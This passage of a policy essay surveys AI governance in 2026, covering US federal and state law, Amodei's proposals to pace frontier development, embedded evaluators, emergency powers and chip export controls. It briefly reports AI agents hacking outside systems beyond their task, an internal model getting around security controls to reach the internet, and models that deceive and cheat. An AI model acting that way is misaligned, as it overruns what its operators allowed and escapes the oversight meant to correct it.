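Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, defends this approach. He told Curi that fixed legislation could become obsolete almost at once and have unintended consequences. That objection is fair against a law that lists particular tests, but weaker against a general duty such as Australia's proposed "failure to prevent" offence. Kupor and other officials also believe that outside audits and reports to boards have consequences under securities law that rival those of traditional regulation. If an auditor tells directors that a control has failed and the company tells investors it works, shareholders and the financial regulator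 can sue.

This gives companies a real reason to be careful, but it protects investors rather than the people whose systems an agent damages. An intrusion into a foreign health agency might hardly affect a company's share price. The pressure is also weaker on private companies, which disclose less, such as OpenAI, which has said it will delay its stock-market listing.

The present arrangement may not last, since an executive that can act quickly by order can reverse itself just as quickly. Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to advise the president. It has asked Trump's scientific advisers to assess the risks to cybersecurity and infrastructure, the biological and dual-use risks, and how to keep models under control and hold someone accountable for them. Kupor says regulation could end up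 divided among several federal agencies. Curi reports a split inside the administration, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent encouraging some oversight while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry about slowing companies down.

### Users without a vote

Kratsios said in New Delhi that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Those users abroad cannot vote for the president whose officials decide which models may go on sale. When Anthropic suspended its two models, customers abroad lost them too. They would also be exposed if US officials approved a dangerous model. Accountability to a public is one of the best arguments for national control, but in this case the government is accountable to less than a quarter of the users.

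Defenders can reply that each country still controls what happens on its own territory. It can ban a product, fine a local subsidiary or make hospitals use a model that runs on domestic servers. Kratsios recommends open models and locally owned data centres partly for this reason, and a government that has both can keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws. But the chips still come from a handful of companies, and a small country that threatens to ban a developer has little to bargain with.

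They can also say that an international body might not give these users much more influence. Most of them would have none under MIRI's two-member council, and most people have never had a say in choosing the International Atomic Energy Agency's officials. This is a good objection to particular designs, but Australia still had no part in deciding how OpenAI monitored its agent.

### A confidential review

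Americans could not see how their own government's review worked either. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework his officials had built under the June order. The signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a conservative small-government group. They argued that early access gives officials the power to deny or restrict the public's use of a model, and that the public should know the rules for using that power. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could lead to regulatory capture and disadvantage small and open-source developers. They added that Congress needs to see the framework to write a law.

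One reason for some secrecy is that a published set of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass and might teach attackers something. Another is that developers must trust officials with unreleased models, and the order provides for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property. The signatories accept that the government may need to withhold some portions, but they want it to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details.

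Confidentiality also hinders mutual recognition, because a foreign regulator could not sensibly rely on an American test result without knowing what the Americans tested and what counted as a pass.

### Washington against the states

"Local" is ambiguous in a federal country. For Kratsios it mostly means national, since he wants Congress to write a single framework for the United States. But California and Colorado have their own AI laws and could claim to be more local.

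In June, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years. The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and in exchange would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. California's SB 53 would be an obvious candidate for preemption. New York City's rule on hiring tools might survive, because it governs how employers use AI. One safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

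By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger federal law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes terms that Reuters learned from people close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators had not published a text, and the negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

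Such a law would address several objections to what the federal government has done so far, since it would bind companies and let a judge review officials' decisions. Until Congress passes one, overriding state laws would remove some of the few binding American rules written specifically for frontier developers.

People who want a single federal rule for AI in the United States argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of state rules. Advocates of a world authority could make the same argument about countries. Defenders of national governance can reply that Californians help elect the Congress that would overrule them, while the world has no elected legislature that could overrule countries.

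## The case for changing the relative pace

Moving authority to a world body, a city or a national capital changes who decides, but not necessarily how quickly. Some people therefore want to narrow the gap in speed by slowing AI development, helping institutions act sooner, or both. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI for the lead in AI, argued for this in three essays in 2026. In June he mainly wanted faster regulation, but by September he also wanted slower development.

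### Testing models like aircraft

In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei thinks AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. He worried that even the measures policymakers were starting to support were at least a year behind the technology.

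Anthropic had until then mostly supported transparency laws such as California's SB 53. Amodei had feared that detailed rules written in 2023 or 2024 would create pointless work and miss the real dangers, an example of the Collingridge dilemma. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview proved good enough at hacking to threaten banks and infrastructure.

He now wanted AI regulation to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three arrive sooner. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of one of those dangers, and with protections against political favouritism.

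The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because a new airliner carries no passengers until it is certified, whereas a company can use a new AI model internally for months before releasing it. Amodei addressed this only in November.

### The petition of July 2026

Anthropic also published a blog post in June asking for a coordinated way to slow or pause AI development. Companies would need to be able to check that their rivals had stopped. Anthropic planned to start working on a mechanism with others. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI had argued that "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*. OpenAI also stressed that no single company or interest group should decide the pace.

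By late July employees of both companies were signing *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition asking the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counts 1,224 signatures from frontier AI companies, and Willison (2026) gives a later figure of 1,324. An early tally found that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and both their companies endorsed the text. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios'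 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The petition did not call for an immediate slowdown. Nate Soares of MIRI thought this far too mild. He argued that if some engineers put a bridge's chance of collapse at 2 to 20 per cent and others put it above 90 per cent, the authorities would close it at once. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent not to have a plan for one.

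At least one fairly concrete plan already existed. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and stop certain research whenever a model fails. Other developers would be told of the failure and stop related work too. The developers would then study the danger, put safeguards in place, and resume only when the safeguards met an agreed standard. The scheme needs no forecast of when AI will become dangerous, because a failed test starts the pause. But it gives a developer that expects its model to fail a reason to choose easy tests.

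### Three steps, beginning inside the companies

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for wanting a slowdown by September. One is recursive self-improvement, in which companies use AI models to build better ones. He thinks this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents hacked outside systems unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

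Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided that companies spend the time on safety. Critics of a pause have always asked what anyone would do with the extra time, and he agrees that in 2023 there was no good answer. He writes that studying the models of that time to learn how to control dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can study those behaviours directly.

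He proposes three steps, which need not happen in order. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with roughly the access of an employee. They would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Without them, nobody outside could tell whether a company that claimed to have slowed down had done so. Anthropic committed to this step alone and began working with METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models.

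In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and a pact to slow down could look like one, so Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Much of the legal problem would disappear if a government ordered the slowdown itself, because the companies would not need an agreement with each other.

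The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can check that the other is complying.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these ideas into five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) explains how most of the principles would work.

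| Principle | What the law would require | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts to train a frontier model or use it internally | Read about serious incidents; regulators or evaluators would get the sensitive details |
| Testing and auditing | Tests for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks | Government could block a release or a training run |
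| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for outside experts | Check that safety practices work as the company describes them |
| Speed limit | A wait before a much more capable model may help to improve later ones | An agency could make the wait longer |
| Pacing the frontier | Safety and security that keep up with capability | An agency could block models that cross a capability threshold without matching safeguards |

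Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, starting when a company has a significantly more capable model. During the wait, the company could not use that model to make future frontier models more capable. This would break the cycle in which each model is immediately used to build its successor. But engineers could keep working with older models, so a 90-day wait would delay the next generation by less than 90 days. Evaluators would also have to judge borderline cases, such as a tool that finds errors in code, which helps both safety researchers and the people training the next model.

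Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own. It also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 others were following. The delay helped the company find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

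Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) calls a wait of 14 days per model generation absurd. He calculates that these waits would add up to 84 days if the point of no return is six generations away. The proposed legal wait would add 12 to 18 months on the same assumptions, but Amodei won't adopt it unless his competitors must do the same. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

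OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports the steps both companies took. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would raise the limits only as they proved their safeguards. OpenAI had insisted in June that governments must make the rules, but Parekh points out that Altman and Brockman's essay gives governments no role and names no enforcer.

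### What to limit

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) defines pacing as choosing how fast to go, and speeding up again when security and resilience allow, which he distinguishes from a pause. He complains that nobody has defined how to do this, and expects policymakers to adopt a flawed method if nobody develops a good one.

The main proposals for slowing AI are limits on computing power and limits on capability. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, favour the first. Under their proposal, companies would regularly disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts the share it uses to make models more capable from 64 to 19 per cent, and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. That would make a slowdown easier for investors to accept, since the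 company would have more to sell in the short run. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration of AI progress, by a year. They doubt this would be enough by itself, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

Amodei considered both compute caps and capability thresholds in September and now prefers thresholds. A compute cap slows a careful company as much as a careless one, whereas a company facing a threshold can go faster by making its models safer. But a threshold depends on tests of whether a model is safe, and an auditor can count chip-hours with more confidence than they can judge safety. If the tests are poor, a threshold could let a dangerous model through and give people false confidence in it.

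### Whether the leader should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic. The company was already ahead in the race and already did much of the testing that Amodei wanted the government to require of everyone. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares on the stock market.

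Karpf is right that Anthropic would gain from some of these measures. A new testing requirement burdens a company least if it already tests, and if everyone slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. The waiting period, however, would most hold back the company with the best model to use in developing the next one. A law that benefits Anthropic could also be good for the public. It matters more who writes the details, and Karpf has a strong case for keeping the industry away from them.

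Karpf's criticism of embedded evaluators is more damaging. Amodei likens them to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the law requires those supervisors and backs them with fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees around them earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. If Anthropic's backers pay them well, they may come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

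METR's first months of closer access to Anthropic give some support to both sides. In November, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and said that an earlier company report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator controlled by Anthropic would probably not have published that. But Anthropic decided what the public could see, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because that evidence could help other developers speed up.

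Pollution control offers better evidence on how to pay inspectors. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own auditors. In a trial published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories. For about half, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and had other inspectors repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluators have no instrument as reliable as a smoke meter, but a government could copy the payment system easily enough.

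Amodei's November principles answer part of Karpf's objection because they would legally require embedded evaluators. But a legal requirement would not guarantee prompt action. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks. Its supervisors had access, authority and much of the relevant information, but still acted too slowly.

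### Slowing one bloc

A slowdown in the United States might let China take the lead. Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) cites Amodei's view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. Amodei wants to protect that lead with tighter controls on exports of chips and chip-making machines, so that the United States has time to be careful.

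*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds that an American slowdown would slow China too. Chinese companies train some of their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, and may steal algorithms or whole models. If American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to copy. This works only while China is behind and depends partly on American progress, because a Chinese company that catches up can keep advancing on its own.

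The main question is how much delay safety requires. If one extra year is enough, the United States might barely be able to take it without losing its lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, and that no domestic plan can provide that much time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because an authoritarian state might build the most powerful AI first.

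Other critics think Dario Amodei's preferred coalition of democracies is too narrow. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* objects that he treats cooperation mainly as an alliance that excludes autocracies. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that one bloc cannot govern a danger on the scale he describes. It proposes that a body with wider legitimacy, working with the UN, should have the power to restrict the most dangerous systems. Whether rivals would accept such a body and could check one another is a separate problem.

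### Rules that outlast their tests

Even a successful slowdown might provide only a year or two, so institutions would still need to act faster. One way, shared by some federated designs, is to write the desired outcome into law and let a technical body update the tests. For example, a statute could require developers to prevent their models from giving serious help to people making biological weapons.

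Amodei writes that fixed requirements for future models worked badly in the voluntary safety policy of his own company, Anthropic. Items that mattered little could take up 95 per cent of the work, he writes, while the list missed some of the biggest risks. Amending a law is much harder than rewriting a company policy. Lawfare similarly warns that the definitions in many American bills may not fit future models.

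Part of the European Union's AI Act can already be updated without a new act. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer. The European Commission can change that threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature still has to pass them.

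Broad performance standards can fail, as they did for houses in New Zealand. In the 1990s the country replaced detailed building rules with such standards. Walls had to keep water out, but builders could choose how. Many used new kinds of cladding over untreated timber, and the timber rotted. Consultants estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes were affected and that the total cost would be NZ$11.3 billion. Inspectors could not tell by looking at a new wall whether it would leak in five years. An AI regulator would have the same trouble enforcing a rule that a model must stay under human control, since the model may pass every test and fail later.

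### Licensed private regulators

The law scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. The government would set the required outcomes and license several private organisations to regulate. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators to design tests and supervise it. Government inspectors would supervise the private regulators and withdraw the licence of any that performed poorly. In June Amodei suggested this as an alternative to testing by a government agency.

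Private regulators could pay staff more than a civil service does and revise their tests more quickly. They would also have a reason to find cheaper ways of detecting the same danger. But if developers can choose their regulator, they may choose the most lenient one, just as they might choose a careless certifier under mutual recognition. The Gujarat trial suggests assigning regulators at random and paying them from a common fund. But this would remove most of the competition for customers that is supposed to make the market work. As a compromise, regulators could compete for licences while the government assigns developers to them.

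In 2025 California considered SB 813, a bill that would have let private bodies certify AI models. An early version gave developers of certified models a defence against injury lawsuits. The bill did not become law that year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that compliance with AI rules should not protect companies from liability, and agrees with it. Without that protection, a developer would have less to gain from hiring a lenient certifier, because the certificate would not give it a defence in court.

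### Emergency powers and their limits

A legislature grants a standing emergency power in advance so that officials can act as soon as a defined danger appears. The EU's AI Act, for example, lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the company if it refuses. The American suspensions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also quick, but officials relied on export controls not designed for the purpose, and Nolan reports that they acted with few rules and little transparency.

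Such powers have a longer record in drug law, which has its own pacing problem. Chemists can slightly alter a banned molecule and sell the result legally until the authorities ban that too. Under American law, the Drug Enforcement Administration can temporarily ban a substance that poses an imminent hazard after giving 30 days' notice. The ban lasts two years and can be extended for a third. In February 2018 the agency banned all drugs closely related to the opioid fentanyl at once, so that chemists could no longer evade the law by changing a few atoms.

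Congress repeatedly extended the temporary ban and made it permanent in July 2025. Civil rights groups had objected that it exposed more people to mandatory prison sentences, including for substances that nobody had shown to be harmful. Fast rule-making often raises such worries because it leaves affected people little time to object and can make a hasty decision hard to undo.

Speed matters most for stopping something, and a stop is often easier to reverse than a permanent rule. An agency could therefore suspend a model immediately for 30 days, but it would have to publish its reasons and convince a court to extend the suspension. Permanent rules could still go through full consultation. Amodei's November principles include a defined administrative process for blocking models, to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. However, even a short suspension can cause harm if a hospital relies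 on the model.

### Regulators that use AI

Regulators might also save time by using AI themselves. In June 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa. One scientist in the earlier pilot said it cut some review tasks from three days to minutes. The next month, CNN reported complaints from employees that Elsa made up studies. Reviewers save much less time if they have to check every reference to avoid approving a drug on made-up evidence.

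Amodei is more interested in the tests that drug approvals depend on. Like Kapoor and colleagues, he thinks computer simulation could replace some of them. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would convince them, so they can accept simulation as soon as it works. This would speed up drug regulation without lowering the standard, but only if the agencies could verify the simulations independently.

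AI may also make public consultation quicker. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. It sorted the responses into nearly the same themes as officials did. The government estimated that such tools could save 75,000 days of work a year across its consultations. If so, officials could keep the full comment period and reduce the months they spend reading the replies.

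But a count of themes can mislead. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million, nearly 18 million of them fake, according to a later investigation by New York's attorney general. Language models make convincing fakes much cheaper to write. Officials also need to notice the single reply that points out a fatal flaw in a rule, and a tool that looks for common themes may well omit it.

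## How global AI really is

Waiting periods, licences and treaties can restrain only the developers that some government can reach. Governments can make rules for advanced AI without a world authority if a few companies in a few countries control it, but even a close alliance of large powers will fail to control it if anyone can build or run it. Both conditions hold in part, because the chips, electricity and data centres used for AI are concentrated, as is the training of models, while access to the finished models and their effects are spread across the world.

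### Inputs

Since 2022, an estimated 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate, from *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI, is based on customs and production records. Only 32 countries have data centres suited to advanced AI development, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency.

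The American lead in AI depends on electricity as well as chips. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The Carnegie Endowment calls that lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition limit construction, while Gulf states offer developers energy and money.

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Some of their chips are abroad, and much of their capacity is for rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Several governments may therefore have some control over the same hardware. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese developer, Malaysia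 can inspect the building, the United States can set conditions for the owner, and China can regulate the customer.

### Training

At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division were together using the computing power of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, based on the sum of median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That was a little over a third of the world total, which Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* puts at about 17.1 million. A government that wanted to limit frontier training would have to control how companies use their chips, because most AI chips do other work and a new developer could rent some of them.

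The United States and China look fairly close in number of models. The United Nations University (UNU) counts 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025. Hardly any other country competes at the frontier. Poleg finds in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the two countries account for nearly all the training compute behind the frontier models in Epoch's database.

### Access and effects

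OpenAI alone has around a billion users, and the leading American platforms' users are mainly abroad, as Kratsios pointed out. But most of them use a model that runs on the company's servers, so the company, or the government of its home country, can cut them off. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 because the US Commerce Department had ordered it to shut out all foreigners, even those living in the United States, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

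Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot shut off the downloaded copies. Both a hospital in Kenya and a criminal can run the model without asking the developer.

Harm is the least concentrated of all. In 2024 fraudsters used a fake video call to trick a Hong Kong employee of the British engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. The Medicare breach connected a company in San Francisco with a server in Australia. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch's *Open-weight models*. An attacker who did the same could have threatened Firefox users in any country.

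Good figures on actual harm are scarce. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls Epoch ran with Ipsos in June and September found no detectable rise in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is somewhat reassuring about the months after Fable 5's launch, but a poll of adults would miss most attacks on companies and public agencies.

### A chip's route to the data centre

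A chokepoint is an input or service controlled by so few actors that regulating them affects the whole field. Advanced chips depend on several of these.

| Step | Who does it | Where a government can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia and other, mostly American, companies | The United States can restrict the design software and the sale of the chip |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced | The Dutch government can refuse an export licence |
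| Fabrication | TSMC in Taiwan | Taiwan can regulate the factory, and the United States can make it check its customers |
| Memory and packaging | Mainly South Korean, American and Taiwanese companies | Their governments can restrict sales |
| Assembly and shipping | Server makers and dealers in many countries | Customs officers can inspect cargo and compare records |
| Data centre | Cloud companies and other operators | The host country can license the site, and the United States can limit what the operator does with American chips |
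| Remote use | Anyone with an account | Governments can make the operator identify its customers |

The United States can control this route well beyond its own borders. Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip made in Taiwan with American software or technology can need a US export licence even if it never enters the United States. Under American rules, chip factories must also presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and so need a licence, unless they can show otherwise. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to order chips through a front company.

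Such controls work quickly because the industry is growing fast. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, chips sold in the past year provide about 60 per cent of all the computing power ever sold (1 − 1/2.5). If a country with 10 per cent of the world's stock kept all its chips but received no more, its share would fall to about 4 per cent in a year.

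China makes its own chips, but it is a long way from replacing Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. This gives South Korea, a major producer of memory chips, more influence over AI than its own models alone would give it.

Control over chips weakens as they move away from the factory. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total. One route may run through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

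### The November 2026 rule

Until November, a Chinese company could use chips it was forbidden to buy by renting time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. In July, Kratsios accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with banned Nvidia chips and of using such chips in Thailand, probably to train its models. He also said Moonshot had built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026).

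A US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses the rental of computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers chips that are switched to this use later, and it counts the computing power of linked data centres together so that operators cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a large customer between sites. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence, because officials fear that dealers there will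 pass the chips on.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 of them. That is far fewer than OpenAI's 1.7 million, but a company just below the threshold could still train a model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. Epoch estimates that K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their rated speed could do in a little over seven months. The experiments before the final run would take more time.

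Moonshot also reportedly expects delays. Its major releases have come about six months apart, but the interval could stretch to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This forecast dates from a week after the rule took effect, and it depends on how strictly officials enforce the rule. The same sources say Z.ai's next flagship model is late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at preventing distillation. The American companies' safeguards are therefore also a chokepoint, one that didn't require legislation. Z.ai had meanwhile released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that it says performs as well as models about three or four times its size.

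### Pax Silica

The United States cannot control the whole supply chain alone, since the Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean governments could each decline to cooperate. Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group, includes many of the countries whose cooperation it needs. The group began with a handful of members in 2025 and had 24 by June 2026, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, India, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. The National does not name Taiwan among the members.

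The group exists mainly to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy. One project, Pax Pass, will speed AI cargo through Panama for trusted partners that accept checks on their shipments. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Thirty-five countries signed a declaration taking the same position.

Even so, Pax Silica has some of what an AI regulator would need, because it can verify cargo and decide who counts as trusted. Its members could refuse chips to data centres that fail a safety inspection, much as Trager and colleagues propose for certified countries. But the group excludes China, so it could impose conditions on Chinese developers without giving them any reason to think the conditions fair.

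### What wears a chokepoint down

Downloadable models are the most direct limit on control. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. In hacking, Epoch estimates a lag of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which also reports that users can remove these models' guardrails. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may be more accurate.

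Since many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, tighter chip controls may make open-weight models lag further behind the frontier. But the controls do not remove models that people have already downloaded. Running capable models also gets easier with time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has also dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Even at the slowest of those rates, a Firefox attack that costs $1,000 now would cost about $110 in a year.

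Training shows a similar pattern. Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Less than seven months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index with about one eighty-sixth of the compute. The figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and distillation may explain some of the difference, but the gap would still be big even if the estimate were far off. This gap matters for any law that relies on a compute threshold. Grok 4 used about fifty times the compute at which the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk, whereas Kimi K2.5 falls below that level.

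American policy has been a further weakness. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed controls on model weights and introduced worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. In January 2026 it also relaxed its policy on sales to China. Officials had by default refused licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but would now consider applications case by case if exporters met the strict conditions listed in Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

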